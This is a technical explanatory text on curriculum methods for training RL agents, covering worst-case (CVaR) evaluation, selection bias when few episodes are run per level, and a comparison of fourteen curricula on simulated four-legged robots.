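SFL runs many extra episodes to find its training levels. In single-robot JaxNav, each search runs 5,000 levels for 2,000 steps each, a total of 10 million steps, while the 50 policy updates that follow use about 6.6 million. Rutherford and colleagues gave SFL fewer updates so that the methods would use equal computing time. The reduction was small because SFL was only about 6% slower than ACCEL. The search is fast because the simulator runs thousands of levels in parallel and the search needs no gradient calculations. In Minigrid, a search took 2.2 seconds and the training that went with it took 35 seconds, so SFL kept the same number of updates as the other methods. In XLand-Minigrid, the researchers matched SFL's running time to PLR's, at about 4 hours 51 minutes each.

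Every method in the four-robot experiment had the same number of updates, but computing time differed. On one type of graphics card, an SFL run took about 25 hours and an ACCEL run about 18, so the extra 38% of computing time could partly explain SFL's lead in this experiment. In the single-robot experiment, SFL used less computing time than PLR⊥, at 46 minutes per run compared with 84.

Matching the methods by training time favours SFL whenever simulation is fast. If simulation took up nearly all of the training time, SFL would make about 40% as many policy updates as DR in the same time in JaxNav. *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (2025), which adapts SFL to train language models, notes that SFL had previously been used in simple, fast environments with millions of levels. Its version instead trains the model on the same attempts used to measure learnability.

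Tuning probably doesn't explain the result in JaxNav. Rutherford and colleagues first tuned the underlying learning algorithm for DR and then used those settings for every method. To tune each method's own settings, they made 60 training runs for SFL, 90 for PLR and 270 for ACCEL, or about 20, 30 and 90 configurations with three seeds each. They varied SFL's settings one at a time but searched over combinations for PLR and ACCEL. In JaxNav, they tuned only with one robot and reused those values with four, so the baselines could have been further from their best with four robots.

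The evidence comes only from four environments with the success-or-failure outcomes that SFL requires. For tasks with graded rewards, Rutherford and colleagues suggest using the variance of the return over repeated plays of the same level, but did not test this.

### How the tail depends on the level generator

Which levels make up the worst 1% depends on what the generator produces. To test the effect of this, Rutherford and colleagues evaluated the agents on 10,000 easier levels, with walls on at most 30% of a JaxNav map and at most 30 walls in a Minigrid maze. SFL kept a clear lead in JaxNav. The methods' results became very similar in Minigrid, where the versions of PLR and ACCEL that update only on replayed levels did slightly better than the others at low α.

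They attribute the difference to what makes each environment hard. A JaxNav robot has to control its speed and steer around corners even on a fairly open map. Movement in Minigrid is simple, and a maze is hard mainly when it has many walls. SFL's lead in Minigrid therefore applies to densely walled mazes, and testing the same agents on sparser mazes would have given no reason to prefer SFL.

The test levels also resemble SFL's training levels, because SFL picks from random levels made by the same generator. ACCEL edits levels, and its levels tend to end up with more walls than those of the other methods. Any skill that ACCEL agents gain on levels the generator rarely produces adds little to their test scores.

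A sample of this size can also miss very rare failures. If an agent always fails on a type of level that makes up one in 10,000 solvable levels, there is a 37% chance that the sample contains no such level. Rutherford and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of SFL, which is that random generation may hardly ever produce a valid level in a vast space of environments.

### Comparing methods on the same levels

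CVaR scores each agent on its own worst levels, so at α = 1% two agents' scores can come from two sets of 100 levels with no overlap. This suits the minimax-regret guarantee, which concerns each policy's own worst case. But a higher CVaR for SFL doesn't show that SFL agents solve all the levels on which PLR agents fail. They may solve only some of those levels and fail on a smaller number that PLR agents solve.

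Rutherford and colleagues addressed this with what they call a domination comparison. For each level, they averaged a method's success rate over all its seeds. They drew a heatmap for each pair of methods, with SFL's success rate on the horizontal axis and the other method's on the vertical axis. A cell's brightness shows how many levels have that combination of success rates. Both methods solve levels on the diagonal equally often. SFL does better on levels below the diagonal, and the other method does better on those above it.

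In single-robot JaxNav, the brightest cells were in the top right corner, where both methods nearly always succeed. Elsewhere, the heatmaps comparing SFL with DR, PLR and ACCEL were generally brighter below the diagonal, where SFL does better, than above it. The four-robot heatmaps showed a similar pattern, and SFL had a slight advantage in Minigrid. SFL therefore also does better on a common set of levels. However, some levels were above the diagonal, so SFL does not strictly dominate the other methods, which would require it to be at least as good on every level.

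The heatmap is weaker evidence about worst cases, because averaging over seeds can hide the failures of individual agents. If ten agents trained by one method each always failed on a different 1% of levels and succeeded everywhere else, every agent would have a CVaR of 0% at α = 1%. Yet nine of the ten agents would succeed on each affected level, so the heatmap would show a success rate of 90%. Testing every agent on the levels that were worst for the other methods' agents would answer the objection directly, but Rutherford and colleagues do not report such a test.

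Some of the spread around the diagonal is also chance. With ten seeds and ten episodes per seed, each success rate comes from 100 attempts. Two equally good methods that both succeed half the time on a level would still differ by about six percentage points on average. This sampling noise spreads levels evenly to both sides, so it can't explain why one side is brighter. Differences between training runs can make one side brighter, because one poor seed lowers a method's success rate on thousands of levels at once. The 10,000 levels are therefore not independent evidence about the training method. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026) uses a later version of the comparison that states how large a difference to expect from sampling episodes alone.

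### Failures that no agent could avoid

Better training may not raise an agent's low score on a solvable level. The solvability test shows only that a route to the goal exists, and an agent that sees a small part of the map may have no way of knowing which route to take. Beukman and colleagues call the regret caused by this missing information "irreducible".

In their pair of indistinguishable T-shaped mazes, an agent that goes left with probability $q$ has success rates of

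$$p_{\text{left}} = q, \qquad p_{\text{right}} = 1-q,$$

so the lower of the two can never exceed 50%, although both mazes pass the solvability test.

Another of their environments has 64 levers, one of which is correct. On some levels the agent can see which lever it is. On the others it has to guess, and no policy can succeed more than 1/64 of the time on average, or about 1.6%. Beukman and colleagues gave the guessing levels ten times the reward, so a curriculum based on regret concentrated on them. They trained agents with PLR⊥ and with their own method, ReMiDi, which first trains on high-regret levels, then moves on to levels that the agent can tell apart from those. Both methods reached the ceiling on the guessing levels. On the levels where the answer was visible, ReMiDi agents succeeded every time and PLR⊥ agents failed.

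An average over the guessing levels alone would make both agents look hopeless when neither could have done better. Only the levels with visible answers contain avoidable failures. A CVaR score mixes the two kinds. Let $C^\star_\alpha$ be the highest CVaR that any single policy can reach with the agent's sensors. An agent's shortfall from a perfect score then has two parts:

$$1 - \text{CVaR}_\alpha(\pi) = \underbrace{(1 - C^\star_\alpha)}_{\text{unavoidable}} + \underbrace{(C^\star_\alpha - \text{CVaR}_\alpha(\pi))}_{\text{avoidable}}.$$

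Nobody knows $C^\star_\alpha$ for JaxNav or Minigrid, so a CVaR of, say, 60% does not show how much an agent could still improve. Comparisons between agents are safer. If one agent scores 80% and another with the same sensors scores 60%, at least 20 points of the second agent's shortfall are avoidable, apart from measurement error. SFL's lead in the tail is therefore evidence that agents trained with the other methods still had avoidable failures.

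Irreducible regret is probably a small part of the tail in single-robot JaxNav. An agent that takes a wrong turn in a maze can usually go back, so poor visibility often delays it but doesn't stop it from reaching the goal. In JaxNav a half turn takes at least 52 steps, so a few wrong turns matter only if the time limit is tight. Beukman and colleagues report that irreducible regret has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks.

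The oracle provides further indirect evidence. It selects levels with a high failure rate, whether or not the agent can still improve on them. When Beukman and colleagues gave PLR⊥ the exact regret in an environment that included T-mazes, it trained almost entirely on the T-mazes and did poorly on ordinary mazes. Rutherford and colleagues' oracle did well in JaxNav. If it kept 100 of every 5,000 levels, as SFL did, then unavoidable failures on much more than 2% of solvable maps would have filled its training set. A smaller share could have gone unnoticed, and CVaR at 1% measures performance on a share that small.

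SFL has no protection against such levels either. An agent that can only guess in a T-maze keeps the maze at maximum learnability however long it trains there. SFL is restricted to deterministic environments, but this does not exclude the maze, because only the agent's guess is random. Neither Rutherford and colleagues nor Beukman and colleagues tested SFL on levels of this kind.

With four robots, a level may be unsolvable even with full knowledge of the map. Rutherford and colleagues check that each robot has a route to its own goal, but not that all four can complete their routes together. For example, suppose two robots, each half a metre wide, start at opposite ends of a dead-end corridor one metre wide, and each robot's goal is the other's starting point. Each has a route to its goal, but side by side they would fill the corridor's full width, leaving no room to pass.

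## How the number of levels and episodes biases a worst-case score

When an evaluator ranks levels using only a few episodes each, the lowest-scoring levels are a mix of the hardest ones and ones where the agent was unlucky. Gilewicz and colleagues illustrate this by simulating 2,000 levels where the agent's true success rate is always 0.5, so the true CVaR at 25% is also 0.5. With four episodes per level, same-episode scoring, which uses the same episodes to pick the worst levels and to score them, gives 0.19. Cross-fitting, which picks the levels on one set of episodes and scores them on another, gives 0.49.

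### Why same-episode scores are too low

The figure of 0.19 follows from the binomial distribution. With a success rate of 0.5, the chance of no success in four episodes is 1/16, or 6.25%, and the chance of exactly one is 4/16, or 25%. The worst quarter of the levels therefore consists of the 6.25% with no success and another 18.75% with one success in four. Their average is

$$\frac{0.0625 \times 0 + 0.1875 \times 0.25}{0.25} = 0.1875.$$

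Adding levels doesn't reduce the bias, because two million levels would contain the same proportion of unlucky ones. Adding episodes reduces it slowly. By the same calculation, the score would be 0.30 with 10 episodes per level and about 0.44 with 100.

Same-episode scoring gives a worst-case score that is, on average, either too low or correct. It picks the set of levels with the lowest observed average, which can't be higher than the observed average of the truly worst levels. In expectation, the observed average of the truly worst levels equals their true average.

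Gilewicz and colleagues use cross-fitting, running two independent passes of four episodes on every level. They pick the worst levels on the first pass and score them on the second, then swap the passes and average the two results. Bad luck in one pass doesn't carry over to the other, so in the simulation the selected levels score about 0.5. With 2,000 levels, chance alone moves this estimate by about 0.01, which accounts for the difference between 0.49 and 0.50. The second run in the 2024 protocol removes the same error.

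### Why fresh episodes can give scores that are too high

The simulation is an easy case for cross-fitting because all the levels are equally hard, so it doesn't matter which ones the evaluator picks. When levels differ in difficulty, an evaluator with only a few episodes may pick the wrong ones. The following hypothetical example uses figures calculated from the binomial distribution.

Suppose an agent has a success rate of 0.5 on 5% of levels and 0.9 on the other 95%. Its true CVaR at 5% is 0.50. An evaluator runs four episodes on each of 10,000 levels and picks the worst 500, choosing at random among ties. The expected counts are:

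| Successes in 4 episodes | Weak levels (0.5) | Other levels (0.9) | Number picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 1 | 32 |
| 1 | 125 | 34 | 159 |
| 2 | 188 | 462 | 309 |
| 3 | 125 | 2,770 | 0 |
| 4 | 31 | 6,233 | 0 |

Only about 245 of the 500 selected levels are weak. The other 255 are ordinary levels on which the agent was unlucky, and there are so many of them because ordinary levels are 19 times as common. In the original episodes, the 500 levels average 0.39. In fresh episodes they average

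$$0.49 \times 0.5 + 0.51 \times 0.9 \approx 0.70.$$

With 10 episodes per level, 79% of the selected levels are weak, and the two scores are 0.47 and 0.58. With 50 episodes, the two kinds of level hardly overlap and both scores are about 0.50.

On average, fresh episodes can overestimate the true CVaR but not underestimate it. They give an unbiased estimate of the true average on the levels that the evaluator picked, and no set of that size has a lower true average than the truly worst levels. For a given set of sampled levels, the true CVaR therefore lies between the expected same-episode score and the expected fresh score.

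A similar problem arises in online experiments where a company tries several versions of a page and adopts the one with the best results. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, separate the error relative to the chosen version's true value from the error relative to the truly best version. The difference between these two errors is what the company loses by choosing the wrong version. With the signs reversed for worst levels, the same accounting gives

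$$\underbrace{0.39 - 0.50}_{\text{total error}} = \underbrace{(0.39 - 0.70)}_{\text{bad luck in the scores}} + \underbrace{(0.70 - 0.50)}_{\text{wrong levels picked}}.$$

Same-episode scoring includes both errors, which partly cancel. Using fresh episodes removes only the first error, so nothing offsets the second, and in this example the fresh score is further from the truth. In their simulations, Berman and colleagues likewise found that cross-fitting works best when the versions are similar and the uncorrected estimate works best when they differ greatly.

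The score also depends on how the evaluator divides the episodes. With eight episodes per level, cross-fitting ranks the levels on only four at a time and gives 0.70 in the example. Ranking on all eight and then scoring the selected 5% of levels on fresh episodes gives 0.62, and running eight fresh episodes on each of those levels adds only 5% to the total number of episodes. Running more fresh episodes on the selected levels would make the 0.62 more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 0.50.

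### How the errors can reverse a ranking

The size of both errors depends on how an agent's success rates vary between levels, so the errors don't cancel when an evaluator compares two agents. If agent D has a success rate of 0.65 on every level, it has a higher true CVaR at 5% than the agent from the last example (agent C), although D's mean is much lower.

| Score at α = 5% | Agent C | Agent D | Higher score |
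|---|---|---|---|
| True CVaR | 0.50 | 0.65 | D |
| Same episodes, 4 per level | 0.39 | 0.17 | C |
| Fresh episodes, 4 per level | 0.70 | 0.65 | C |
| Same episodes, 10 per level | 0.47 | 0.34 | C |
| Fresh episodes, 10 per level | 0.58 | 0.65 | D |

Same-episode scoring underestimates D because its result on any level depends heavily on chance, which gives it low scores on many levels through bad luck. Scoring on fresh episodes measures D correctly but overestimates C, because four episodes don't reliably identify its weak levels. With four episodes, both methods lead to the wrong choice of agent, and adding levels would not change that.

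This kind of reversal can happen only if the agent still solves its weak levels fairly often. If C always failed on its weak levels, all of them would show four failures in four episodes, and very few ordinary levels would.

### Dividing a budget between levels and episodes

Banks face the same trade-off when they estimate how much a portfolio could lose. They use a method called nested simulation, in which they simulate many market scenarios and then run further simulations within each one to value the portfolio. The scenarios correspond to levels and the inner simulations to episodes. The risk measures this method can estimate include expected shortfall, which is another name for CVaR.

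Gordy and Juneja (2008), in *Nested Simulation in Portfolio Risk Measurement*, worked out how to divide a fixed budget. They assume that the losses have a smooth distribution and that the same inner simulations serve to rank and to score the scenarios. In terms of levels and episodes, with $N$ levels and $m$ episodes on each, the random error depends mainly on $N$ and the bias on $m$. The expected squared error is approximately

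$$\frac{V}{N} + \frac{b^2}{m^2},$$

where $V$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the agent, the levels and α. If the evaluator can afford $B = Nm$ episodes, the error is smallest at

$$m^\star = \left(\frac{2b^2}{V}\right)^{1/3} B^{1/3}, \qquad N^\star = \left(\frac{V}{2b^2}\right)^{1/3} B^{2/3}.$$

An evaluator with eight times the budget should therefore run twice as many episodes on each of four times as many levels, which halves the typical error. Broadie, Du and Moallemi (2011), in *Efficient Risk Estimation via Nested Sequential Simulation*, show that the squared error shrinks in proportion to $B^{-2/3}$ under the best division of the budget $B$, but only $B^{-1/2}$ if levels and episodes per level grow by the same factor.

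Gordy and Juneja estimated the probability of a large loss in a numerical example with 100 positions. With a budget of 1,024 inner simulations, the best split was more than 165 scenarios with fewer than 6 simulations each. With 64 times that budget, the best split used about 23 simulations per scenario. These numbers don't transfer directly to agents, because $V$ and $b$ differ between problems. Broadie and colleagues report that such constants are critical in practice and hard to estimate in advance.

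For success rates, the bias of same-episode scoring can be written more explicitly. Let $q$ be the success rate at the edge of the worst α of levels, and let $f(q)$ be the density of levels around it. Following Gordy and Juneja's derivation gives

$$\text{bias} \approx -\frac{f(q)\,q(1-q)}{2\alpha m}.$$

The printed formula omits the factor α from the denominator, although the preceding steps include it. Suppose an agent's success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so its true CVaR at 25% is 0.125. With 10 episodes per level, the formula with α included predicts a bias of −0.0375, while an exact calculation gives −0.034. An estimate from fresh episodes is too high by the same 0.034.

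For that agent, 10 episodes on each of 10,000 levels would be a poor use of 100,000 episodes, because the random error from sampling levels would be only about 0.003, a tenth of the bias. According to the formulas, about 75 episodes on each of 1,340 levels would be best, reducing the typical total error from 0.034 to about 0.009. These figures are for α = 25%. At α = 1%, only 13 of the 1,340 levels would be in the tail, so an evaluator interested in rare failures needs more levels, even if that adds some bias.

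How fast the bias shrinks also depends on the smoothness assumption. If all levels are equally hard, as in the simulation of 2,000 levels, the bias shrinks as $1/\sqrt{m}$ instead of $1/m$, so halving it takes four times as many episodes. If there is a clear gap between weak and ordinary levels, as for agent C, the bias eventually shrinks much faster. For a percentile, such as the 20th percentile in the XLand studies, even the direction of the bias is unknown in advance. *Sequential Design and Spatial Modeling for Portfolio Tail Risk Measurement* (2017) cites this result for value at risk, the percentile that banks use.

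The best division between levels and episodes per level also depends on how much results vary by chance within a level. A maze agent that always takes the same action in the same situation gets the same result in every episode of a level, so one episode per level is enough and there is no selection bias. *Nested Simulation Methods for Sobol' Index Estimation* (2026) studies a related problem, estimating how much results vary between scenarios, and shows formally that the best division there depends on the share of the total variance that comes from differences between scenarios.

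### Getting more from the same episodes

An evaluator can reduce the bias without running more episodes. Gordy and Juneja propose the jackknife, which estimates the bias by recalculating the score from part of the data. In the simplest version, the evaluator doubles the score from all the episodes and subtracts the average of the two halves' scores. Gordy and Juneja tested the jackknife on the probability of a large loss, with 32 inner simulations per scenario. It reduced the bias from 9.04 to −0.29 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), but the standard deviation of a single scenario's result rose from 0.104 to 0.128.

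The jackknife would work well for agent C with four episodes. The same-episode score is 0.39 on all four episodes and 0.28 on two, so the corrected score is 2 × 0.39 − 0.28 = 0.50. But in the simulation with identical levels, the jackknife would raise the score only from 0.19 to about 0.38, because the bias there doesn't shrink the way the correction assumes.

Another option is to run more episodes on the levels where they could change the result. Broadie and colleagues do this when estimating the probability of a large loss, by repeatedly choosing the scenario in which one more simulation would affect the estimate most. In theory, the squared error of their method falls almost as fast as $B^{-4/5}$, and in their experiments it performed up to a hundred times better than competing methods.

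A simple version would help with agent C. The evaluator could run four episodes on every level, drop the 63% of levels where the agent succeeded every time, and run 16 more on each of the rest. That averages 10 episodes per level. If the evaluator ranks the remaining levels by the 16 additional episodes and scores the worst 500 on new episodes, the expected score is 0.54, compared with 0.58 when every level gets 10 episodes. However, the first round also drops about 6% of the weak levels.

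Some finance methods also share information between scenarios. *Sample Recycling for Nested Simulation with Application in Portfolio Risk Measurement* (2022) reuses inner simulations across scenarios, and *Improved Convergence Rate of Nested Simulation with LSE on Sieve* (2023) fits a regression across them. An evaluator could similarly predict success from features of a level, such as the number of walls. This would be risky for mazes because moving one block can open or close a route. A regression could smooth away the isolated failures that the test is meant to find.

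### What a very small α leaves

At α = 0.1%, a sample of 10,000 levels leaves 10 in the tail. Suppose 0.1% of levels have a success rate of 0.5 and the rest 0.9, and the evaluator runs 10 episodes on each. The agent will succeed in five or fewer episodes on about 6 of the 10 weak levels, but also on about 16 of the 9,990 ordinary ones. On average, fewer than half of the 10 levels selected as worst will be weak, and fresh episodes on those 10 will give a score of about 0.72 when the true CVaR is 0.50. With the same number of episodes, the score was 0.58 when weak levels made up 5% of the total.

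Even if the evaluator knew every success rate exactly, having few levels in the tail would make the score too high on average. Agent B from the earlier CVaR table always fails on 5% of levels and always succeeds on the rest, so its true CVaR at 5% is zero. A random sample of 100 levels contains five failures on average, but often only three or four. The worst five levels then include some that the agent always solves, which raises the score above zero. Samples with more than five failures don't offset this, because their score is still zero. The average score is therefore about 0.17 with 100 levels, compared with about 0.02 with 10,000.

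### What zero failures proves

If an agent succeeds on every sampled level, the evaluator can still put an upper limit on its failure rate. Suppose each of $N$ independent trials consists of drawing a new level and running one episode on it, and the agent fails with probability $p$. The chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^N$. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

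Zero failures on 10,000 levels therefore leaves room for an average failure rate of 0.03%. All of those failures could fall on a few levels, so the bound on CVaR is weaker. The average failure rate over the worst α of levels can be as high as $3/(N\alpha)$:

| Levels, all solved | Upper bound on average failure rate | Lower bound on CVaR at 5% | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
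| 1,000 | 0.3% | 94% | 70% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 99.4% | 97% | 70% |

A perfect score on 100 levels thus gives no assurance at all about the worst 1%.

Repeated episodes on the same level don't count as independent trials. Running 100 episodes on each of 100 levels produces 10,000 episodes, but the sample contains only 100 levels and can easily miss a rare type of level. Extra episodes help detect levels where the agent fails only occasionally. On a level with a success rate of 0.9, the agent fails in a single episode 10% of the time, and at least once in 10 episodes 65% of the time.

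The bound covers only the distribution the evaluator drew the levels from. It doesn't apply to levels that an adversarial search has visited, because the search doesn't draw them independently.

### What researchers need to report

Readers can interpret a tail score only if they know which levels it covers. Researchers should state how they generated the levels, how many they drew, what α they used and how many levels were in the tail. They should also explain how they tested solvability, because this step can introduce its own selection bias. If an evaluator counts a level as solvable only when some agent has solved it, and scores the agents on the same episodes, every level in the test will have at least one success. Gilewicz and colleagues avoid this by using one pass to identify solvable levels and the other to score them.

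The number of episodes used for ranking matters more than the total number. Researchers should say whether they scored the levels on the ranking episodes or on fresh ones, whether the agent chose its actions at random during the test, and how they broke ties. In the example with agent C, 309 of the selected levels came from a group of about 650 with the same score. If the code breaks ties by list order and the list runs from easy to hard, it will pick too many easy levels.

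An evaluator who runs fresh episodes already has the original ones, and can publish both the same-episode score and the fresh score without running any more. A wide gap between the two, such as 0.39 and 0.70, would show readers that the test used too few episodes per level. A standard error over training seeds doesn't reveal this problem. If the evaluator tests every seed with the same four episodes per level, the bias shifts all the scores in the same direction, and the error bars can be narrow around the wrong value.

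## Fourteen curricula compared on five four-legged robots

Most comparisons of UED methods use mazes, other grid worlds or two-dimensional walking robots. In a preprint dated 30 October 2026, Gilewicz and colleagues ran 14 training methods on five simulated four-legged robots crossing rough ground. No method did best on every robot and every set of test levels. The team also tested whether the gains from curricula come simply from practice on easy levels. On four of the five robots, training on random easy levels without selecting among them nearly matched the best curricula on mild terrain. It usually fell behind them on harder or unfamiliar terrain.

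### The robots, the terrain and the training methods

The robots are Wrocław University of Science and Technology's W01-TEK, Unitree's Go1 and Go2, Google's Barkour vB, and Boston Dynamics' Spot. The agent receives commands for its forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate, but it can't see the ground. An episode is a success if the robot never falls and finishes at least one metre, scaled to the robot's size, from where it started.

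Eight parameters fix a level: the slope, the height and width of stairs, the height and wavelength of smooth bumps, the width of gaps, and the height and size of blocks. At the extremes, the ground slopes 18° up or 20° down, steps go 5 cm up or 8 cm down, and gaps are 6 cm wide. These lengths also scale with the robot. A difficulty $d$ between 0 and 1 shrinks any level $\theta$ towards flat ground:

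$$\theta_d = \theta_{\text{flat}} + d\,(\theta - \theta_{\text{flat}}).$$

At $d = 1$ the level stays as drawn, and at $d = 0$ it is flat.

All methods train the same network with the same learning algorithm and differ only in the levels they propose. Each round of training uses 256 levels, with 32 simulated copies of the robot on each. W01-TEK agents train for 300 million steps and the others for a billion. Each method has five seeds per robot, for a total of 350 runs.

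| Method | Source of new levels | How it selects or adjusts levels |
|---|---|---|
| DR | Full difficulty | None |
| DR-easy | d = 0.1 | None |
| DR-mixed | Random d from 0 to 1 | None |
| Terrain-CL | 256 fixed levels, each with an adjustable d | Raises or lowers d according to results |
| PLR⊥ | Full difficulty | Replays levels with high PVL |
| SFL | Full difficulty | Replays levels with high learnability |
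| ACCEL | d = 0.1, then small edits | Replays levels with high PVL |
| ACCEL-grow | As ACCEL, but edits also move levels away from flat | Replays levels with high PVL |
| ACCEL-SFL | As ACCEL-grow | Replays levels with high learnability |
| ACCEL-LP | As ACCEL | Replays levels on which the agent's return has risen since its last visit |
| PAIRED, PAIRED+UniBC, PAIRED+BiBC | Learned teacher | Teacher maximises the gap between two agents |
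| PAIRED+Evo | d = 0.1, then small edits | Replays levels with a large gap between two agents |

Terrain-CL adapts a standard procedure for training legged robots. Each of the 256 training slots keeps one random level for the whole run and presents it at one of 11 difficulties, from $d = 0$ to $d = 1$. If at least half of the 32 copies succeed, the slot moves up one difficulty. If the copies cover less than half the commanded distance on average, it moves down one. A slot that passes the top difficulty restarts at a random difficulty. The method doesn't require estimating regret or storing past levels.

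In the UniBC variant of PAIRED, the protagonist imitates the antagonist. In BiBC, the two agents imitate each other.

The method called SFL here is PLR⊥ with learnability as its score. It lacks the original SFL's regular search through new random levels, so the robot results can't confirm or refute the original method's lead.

### Who leads on which test

The test levels come in four sets. Two use the same 2,048 random levels, one at $d = 0.25$ (mild levels) and the other at $d = 0.5$. The third is a separate draw of 2,048 random levels at full difficulty. The fourth is a held-out suite with seven families of regular terrain: stairs up and down, slopes up and down, trenches, waves and blocks. Each family has 64 levels at each of four strengths, for a total of 1,792. Some of these levels go beyond anything in training, such as those with upward steps of 8 cm.

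Gilewicz and colleagues run each agent through every level twice, with four episodes per level each time, and use the results to calculate a cross-fitted CVaR at 25%. The agent chooses its actions deterministically, so the randomness comes mainly from the commands. A command to turn sharply can bring a robot back near its starting point, so even a robot that followed every command perfectly would sometimes fall short of the required distance. The preprint estimates that such a robot would cover it only about 62% of the time on Spot, 70% on Go1 and Go2, and 95% on Barkour. A score of 64% on Go1 is therefore close to the maximum.

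The leaders on four of the robots were:

| Robot | Mild levels, mean | Mild levels, CVaR at 25% | Held-out suite, mean | Full difficulty, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W01-TEK | ACCEL-grow, 91.2% | ACCEL-grow, 91.2% | ACCEL-grow, 59.0% | Terrain-CL, 43.5% |
| Go1 | ACCEL-LP, 64.0% | ACCEL-LP, 63.7% | Terrain-CL, 45.8% | Terrain-CL, 19.1% |
| Go2 | Terrain-CL, 34.1% | Terrain-CL, 28.9% | ACCEL, 33.4% | ACCEL, 4.4% |
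| Barkour | Terrain-CL, 60.1% | Terrain-CL, 51.9% | SFL, 45.2% | Terrain-CL, 5.0% |

Spot's mild levels are a poor test of the methods, because all 14 score between 14.1% and 17.9%. PAIRED+BiBC scores highest on them and also on Spot's held-out suite, where it reaches 23.2%, but it scores 0.2% on Go2's mild levels. The ranking of methods on Spot's mild levels is uncorrelated or even negatively correlated with the rankings on the other robots.

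Gilewicz and colleagues form a top group for each robot and test set, containing the method with the best mean and every method not significantly worse. Five robots and four test sets give 20 top groups. Terrain-CL is in 13 of them and ACCEL in 11. DR-mixed, ACCEL-LP and PAIRED+BiBC are in seven each, SFL is in five and DR-easy in four. Plain DR, PLR⊥ and PAIRED+UniBC are in none.

### Easy levels or curation?

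DR-easy and DR-mixed are there to separate the effect of easy levels from the effect of choosing levels. Four of the methods allow a rough two-way comparison. DR and PLR⊥ draw full-difficulty levels, while DR-easy and ACCEL start from easy ones. Of the four, only PLR⊥ and ACCEL curate, meaning they choose which levels to replay.

| Test | DR: full difficulty, no curation | PLR⊥: full difficulty, curated | DR-easy: easy, no curation | ACCEL: easy, curated |
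|---|---|---|---|---|
| W01-TEK, mild | 84.5% | 86.9% | 90.2% | 90.5% |
| Go1, mild | 34.9% | 45.9% | 61.6% | 53.7% |
| Go2, mild | 20.0% | 23.7% | 33.2% | 27.8% |
| Barkour, mild | 20.9% | 33.5% | 59.5% | 54.7% |
| W01-TEK, held-out | 52.5% | 55.1% | 55.4% | 57.5% |
| Go1, held-out | 30.2% | 38.3% | 38.6% | 45.1% |
| Go2, held-out | 20.4% | 24.1% | 23.8% | 33.4% |
| Barkour, held-out | 22.3% | 37.0% | 28.3% | 38.3% |

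On the mild test levels, training DR on easy levels helps more than adding curation for all four robots. ACCEL, which adds curation and edits to the easy levels, does no better than DR-easy on W01-TEK and scores lower on the other three, so an easy start is enough to explain the gains on this test. But on the held-out suite, ACCEL beats DR-easy by 2 to 10 points on every robot, and on Barkour curation helps DR more than easy levels do. The comparison can't separate the effect of ACCEL's curation from that of its edits, which produce harder levels over time.

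Mild levels also favour methods that train on similar terrain. DR rarely does, although Gilewicz and colleagues call these levels in-distribution. Five of the eight parameters control obstacle size. A full-difficulty level is as gentle as a mild one only if all five fall within a particular quarter of their range, which has a probability of $0.25^5$, or about one in 1,000. In a billion steps on Go1, DR trains on roughly 104,000 levels, of which about 100 would be that gentle. On Barkour, DR agents succeed in 90.9% of episodes on flat ground but only 20.9% on mild levels.

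DR also does badly on full-difficulty levels, the only kind it trains on. On Go1 it solves 3.9% of them, while DR-easy, which never trains above $d = 0.1$, solves 13.2%. Most full-difficulty levels on Go1 are apparently too hard for an untrained agent to learn from. On W01-TEK, where agents solve many full-difficulty levels, the two methods are close, with DR at 36.0% and DR-easy at 37.8%.

Terrain-CL and DR-mixed both cover the whole range of difficulties, but only Terrain-CL adjusts the difficulty to the agent's results. On W01-TEK this makes little difference. DR-mixed scores 89.9% on mild levels and 58.5% on the held-out suite, compared with 87.7% and 58.9% for Terrain-CL. On Barkour, DR-mixed scores 36.4% and 34.2%, while Terrain-CL scores 60.1% and 42.8%. Adjusting the difficulty seems to matter most when much of the terrain is too hard for the agent. Terrain-CL uses only 256 base levels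 per run, so its results don't depend on a large supply of new levels.

### Narrow gaps account for much of the ranking

Gilewicz and colleagues also tested each terrain feature by itself, with everything else flat, and recorded the largest size at which agents still succeeded half the time. On Go1 and Barkour, the results for gaps closely follow the scores on mild levels:

| Method | Go1: widest gap | Go1: mild levels | Barkour: widest gap | Barkour: mild levels |
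|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACCEL-LP | 2.7 cm | 64.0% | 1.5 cm | 59.0% |
| Terrain-CL | 2.1 cm | 62.3% | 1.4 cm | 60.1% |
| DR-easy | 2.1 cm | 61.6% | 1.5 cm | 59.5% |
| DR-mixed | 2.0 cm | 61.2% | 0 | 36.4% |
| ACCEL-SFL | 1.4 cm | 57.0% | 1.4 cm | 59.9% |
| ACCEL | 0.8 cm | 53.7% | 1.0 cm | 54.7% |
| ACCEL-grow | 0.4 cm | 49.4% | 0.7 cm | 51.1% |
| SFL | 0.2 cm | 45.1% | 0 | 31.1% |
| PLR⊥ | 0 | 45.9% | 0 | 33.5% |
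| DR | 0 | 34.9% | 0 | 20.9% |

Nearly every mild level has gaps, which are at most 1.5 cm wide. DR-mixed agents learned to cross gaps on Go1, where they scored among the best, but not on Barkour, where they scored far below the leaders. The four PAIRED variants can't cross gaps on either robot, and all score below 34%. This is a correlation between test results, but it suggests that much of the ranking on these two robots depends on whether agents can cross gaps.

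The simulator stores ground heights at points 5 cm apart, so a one-centimetre gap probably turns into scattered pits 15 cm deep, which would explain why it stops a robot.

Gaps also help explain why the leaders change on the held-out suite. Only four of its 28 combinations of family and strength are trenches. Even the narrowest trench, at 5 cm, is wider than any method's agents can usually cross on Go1 or Barkour, so skill with small gaps adds little to those robots' scores. SFL's agents cannot cross gaps on Barkour, but they lead its suite because they handle the highest upward steps (4.4 cm) and the highest blocks (4.0 cm). A developer who looked only at that score could deploy a robot that can't cross a narrow gap. ACCEL-LP has the opposite profile, with 59.0% on Barkour's mild levels and 30.1% on its suite.

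### What the tail scores add to the mean

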